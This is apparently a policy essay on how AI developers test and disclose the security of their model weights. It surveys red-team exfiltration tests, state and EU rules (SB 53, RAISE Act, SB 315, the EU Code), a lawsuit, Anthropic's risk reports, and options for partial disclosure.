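> From January to June, outside testers with an employee's access tried four times to copy a decoy file from the systems that hold our model weights. In one attempt, they removed more data than our limit allows, but not enough for a usable copy. We repaired the weakness within two weeks, and a second firm confirmed the repair. We wrongly said in our framework that two people approved all access to the weights, when one program was an exception until March.

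The last two reports both correct the false claim, although the correction is the part a company would most like to leave out. The public version also gives the number of attempts, so readers know that one of four succeeded. Readers should not use this result to rank companies, because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 81 per cent.

### What the laws require

American state law would have required very little of this. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) puts its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes, among other things, how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders.

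SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, but it does not require a security test. A developer that promises a yearly red-team exercise and skips it breaks the law, so developers have a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague.

The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company follows its framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The invented developer could probably have relied on that exception until 3 March, when it learned that its claim about two-party approval was wrong. Leaving the claim on its website after that would have been much harder to defend.

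Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition therefore excludes a theft in which a spy copied a complete model and secretly used it without causing death or injury. It also excludes a test in which a red team succeeded in stealing a decoy.

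The largest developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis of the amendments, but the office now receives them in confidence. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes a single report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. Indicators of insider threats would go mainly to regulators and be left out of the public summary. Developers could report the results of insider tests in the same way.

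SB 53 gives directors another source of information by requiring large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel for staff who work on these risks. Developers must share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any director whom a report accuses. The Act also protects these staff from retaliation if they warn the authorities of a serious danger. But the amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it does not cover an outside red team that discovers a cover-up.

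The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final text of the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act closely follows California's law, including its narrow definition of weight theft. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and may add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. The RAISE Act does not require a penetration test, but the department has experience setting such requirements because it already requires yearly tests from many of the banks and insurers it supervises.

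California and New York both considered requiring outside audits but dropped the idea. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, starting in 2030 so that the new AI auditing industry had time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists audits among the proposals missing from the final version of New York's law.

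*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. The bill passed the state's House by 110 votes to none and its Senate by 52 to five (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

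The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially followed its framework, where it has significantly departed from it, and whether its internal controls work (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, 2026). Auditors must be competent, have no financial interest in the developer and see unredacted material, and their pay may not depend on the result (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

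An audit improves on publishing a framework alone, but the auditor does not have to attack the company's systems. If the only commitment in the framework is that the company "regularly tests its network", the auditor can confirm that tests took place without learning whether anyone could steal the model weights.

Regulators and the public will see little of the evidence. The developer publishes a summary of the audit and gives regulators a redacted version, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that, but that no state body has an explicit right to read it. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who reads the full report.

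The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a security test. Signing is voluntary, and is one way for companies to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties, including adequate cybersecurity, for the most capable models. A signatory states which attackers its security should withstand, then adopts measures strong enough to withstand them. The Code's listed measures include independent external security reviews and red-teaming, but a signatory may use alternatives that achieve the same objective.

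Signatories to the Code report to the EU's AI Office and include any outside security reviews they have, as far as confidentiality allows. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days. The Code does not set a pass mark for a red-team exercise.

| Rule | Does it require a security test? | Does it require a report of results? | Does it require a published framework? |
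|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No, unless the company's own framework promises one | Of risk assessments, in summary; not of security tests | Yes |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No, with the same exception | As in California | Yes, "in detail" |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | No, but a yearly outside audit from 2028 | A public audit summary and a redacted report for the state | Yes |
| EU Code (for signatories) | Yes, or an equivalent measure | To the AI Office | A summary, where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks |

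None of them goes as far as DORA, which requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led tests. The American rules may still change. DLA Piper reports that a bipartisan federal draft, the "Great American AI Act", also includes independent audits.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and these are capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. New York's cap rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois Acts expressly bar private lawsuits under them, while California's does not. A company in Hugging Face's position would probably have to sue under other law.

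On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. SB 53 has penalties for broken promises, misleading statements and missing reports, but none for weak security itself. The allegation therefore raises the broader question of how far a developer must answer for harm it could have foreseen.

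Security records are likely to matter a great deal in such a case. The state could argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, citing the responders' advice on 27 June to let the run continue and the two employees' emails about monitoring. OpenAI could answer that it had tested its sandbox and that its responders did not understand what they were seeing.

How courts assign liability could change how willing companies are to test. If courts punish developers mainly for what they knew, a written finding increases a developer's legal risk. Some companies would then commission fewer tests, or run them through their lawyers to keep the results confidential, and engineers might see fewer of the results. It would be much better for security if courts asked what a careful developer would have known, because skipping a test would then be no defence and a record of prompt repairs would be useful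 evidence of care.

### Anthropic's voluntary reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must describe its security measures, discuss how well they work and say whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. It must also track and report any noteworthy later departures from the practices it described.

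Some groups see more of Anthropic's report than the public does. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report and the internal criticism of it. At least 200 employees see the complete text, and other staff with regular clearance see a version with minimal redactions. Until July, the policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to the complete text. Anthropic narrowed the group because some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The change sensibly protects against spies, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice if the public version were misleading.

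Anthropic may redact text for legal reasons, or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to explain it briefly, but warns that the explanations will often be very general.

Outside reviewers may see everything except what the law or Anthropic's legal rights prevent it from sharing. They publish their own commentary, which Anthropic asks for within 30 days. They also judge the redactions, including whether any hidden passage matters to their disagreements with the company. Having them judge the redactions is probably the policy's best idea, because readers who cannot see the hidden text still learn whether an independent reviewer thinks it should stay hidden.

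The policy requires such a review if the Trust asks for one, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. A model's weights can be well worth stealing long before it reaches that point, but until then the policy requires a review only at the Trust's request. Reviewers need expertise in evaluating models' dangerous abilities and tendencies, which is different from knowing how to break into a network. Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers, so it could give the security chapter to a former red-team leader, but the policy does not require this.

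Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out its future goals. All full-time staff can see it, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic does not treat the goals as binding, but its Risk Reports must mention any that it changes or misses, so outsiders can at least compare the plan with the result. However, some goals measure effort, such as launching ambitious research projects on security. A company could meet that goal even if every red team that year reached its model weights.

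### Lessons from seven other regimes

Other industries have decades of experience with security rules. In a RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven American regimes, which cover chemical plants, nuclear power, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, classified contracts and other sensitive defence information. The successful regimes needed a capable overseer, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. Fewer companies complied where one of these was weak.

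The clearest lesson for AI developers is about verification, because companies that assessed themselves often got it wrong. The Department of Defense at first let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. In 2019, its auditors examined a sample and found contractors that lacked multifactor authentication and protected sensitive information poorly. Health regulators found similarly widespread failures once they began auditing organisations that had assessed themselves.

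Outside checks can be poor too. Researchers found that some scanners used to certify payment-card companies missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The chemical regulator left its cybersecurity guidance unchanged for more than a decade. At one point, the office that enforces health privacy had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or about one for every 17,000. Frontier AI should be easier to supervise in this respect because there are few developers.

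Voluntary standards worked poorly on the electricity grid because some companies ignored them. Congress made them enforceable in 2005, after a series of blackouts. Most regulators then used penalties sparingly and gave companies a plan and a deadline for repairs. Some also relied on embarrassment. The health department, for example, has a public page, often called the "wall of shame", that lists every breach affecting more than 500 people.

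Mitch and colleagues set out four options for AI, ranging from mandatory federal standards to self-regulation with government help. Mandatory standards scored highest for security and likely compliance, but worst for the burden on industry. They are the only option in which verification includes independent penetration testing by the government. The federal-procurement and industry-certification schemes rely on scans and periodic outside audits.

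These rankings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues could not say which regimes worked best because there is too little public data on how secure the regulated companies are. Policymakers would need that evidence to choose between the regimes, but it had been kept secret.

### Between publishing everything and publishing nothing

Publishing a weakness helps attackers most before it is fixed, and may still help them afterwards if a rival company has the same weakness. But if the company publishes nothing, outsiders have to trust that it tested the right pathway and made the repair, and RAND's study suggests that such trust is not enough. In practice, the choice is among several kinds of partial disclosure.

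Summary ratings reveal the least to a thief, but they are also the easiest to misread, as the ratings reported in December 2026 showed. A useful rating needs a named assessor, a date, a scope and a published method. Even then, it does not show how close the result was. In a test with a 25-gigabyte limit, a developer that lost 24 gigabytes and one that lost nothing would both pass.

Trusted reviewers can examine the evidence directly, so they can notice when a test left out the hardest attack route. But the public has to trust the reviewers, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a firm that reviews several developers can accidentally pass secrets between them. They suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as reading rooms on the developer's premises and records of every file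 a reviewer opens. It would also help if someone other than the developer chose the reviewer, since a firm that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

With delayed publication, the company releases the attack story after a retest has confirmed the repair, perhaps 90 days later, so that other developers can check their own systems. Outsiders learn the most from this option, but it suits ordinary faults, such as a forgotten key, better than flaws in a data centre's basic design, which could take years to repair. Leaving out the company's name offers little protection because the industry has so few companies. For example, California will publish anonymous yearly totals of safety incidents from 2027, but readers may easily guess which developer a single serious incident involved.

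Remediation statistics cost little to produce and reveal almost nothing about where to attack, but a company can easily make them look good. A developer that fixes 95 of 100 findings can report a 95 per cent success rate even if the other five form a complete route to its model weights. A more informative report would give the number of proven routes to the weights that stayed open for more than 30 days and the number of repairs that an independent tester confirmed.

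The best combination is probably regular statistics of this kind, public comments on what the company left out from a reviewer who has read the full reports, and accounts of the attacks, published once the fixes have held. A company that is alone in reporting that testers succeeded once in four attempts will look less secure than its rivals, and perhaps the easiest to steal from. Regulators could remove this disadvantage by requiring the same figures from every developer on the same day, and New York's new office may already have the power to do so.
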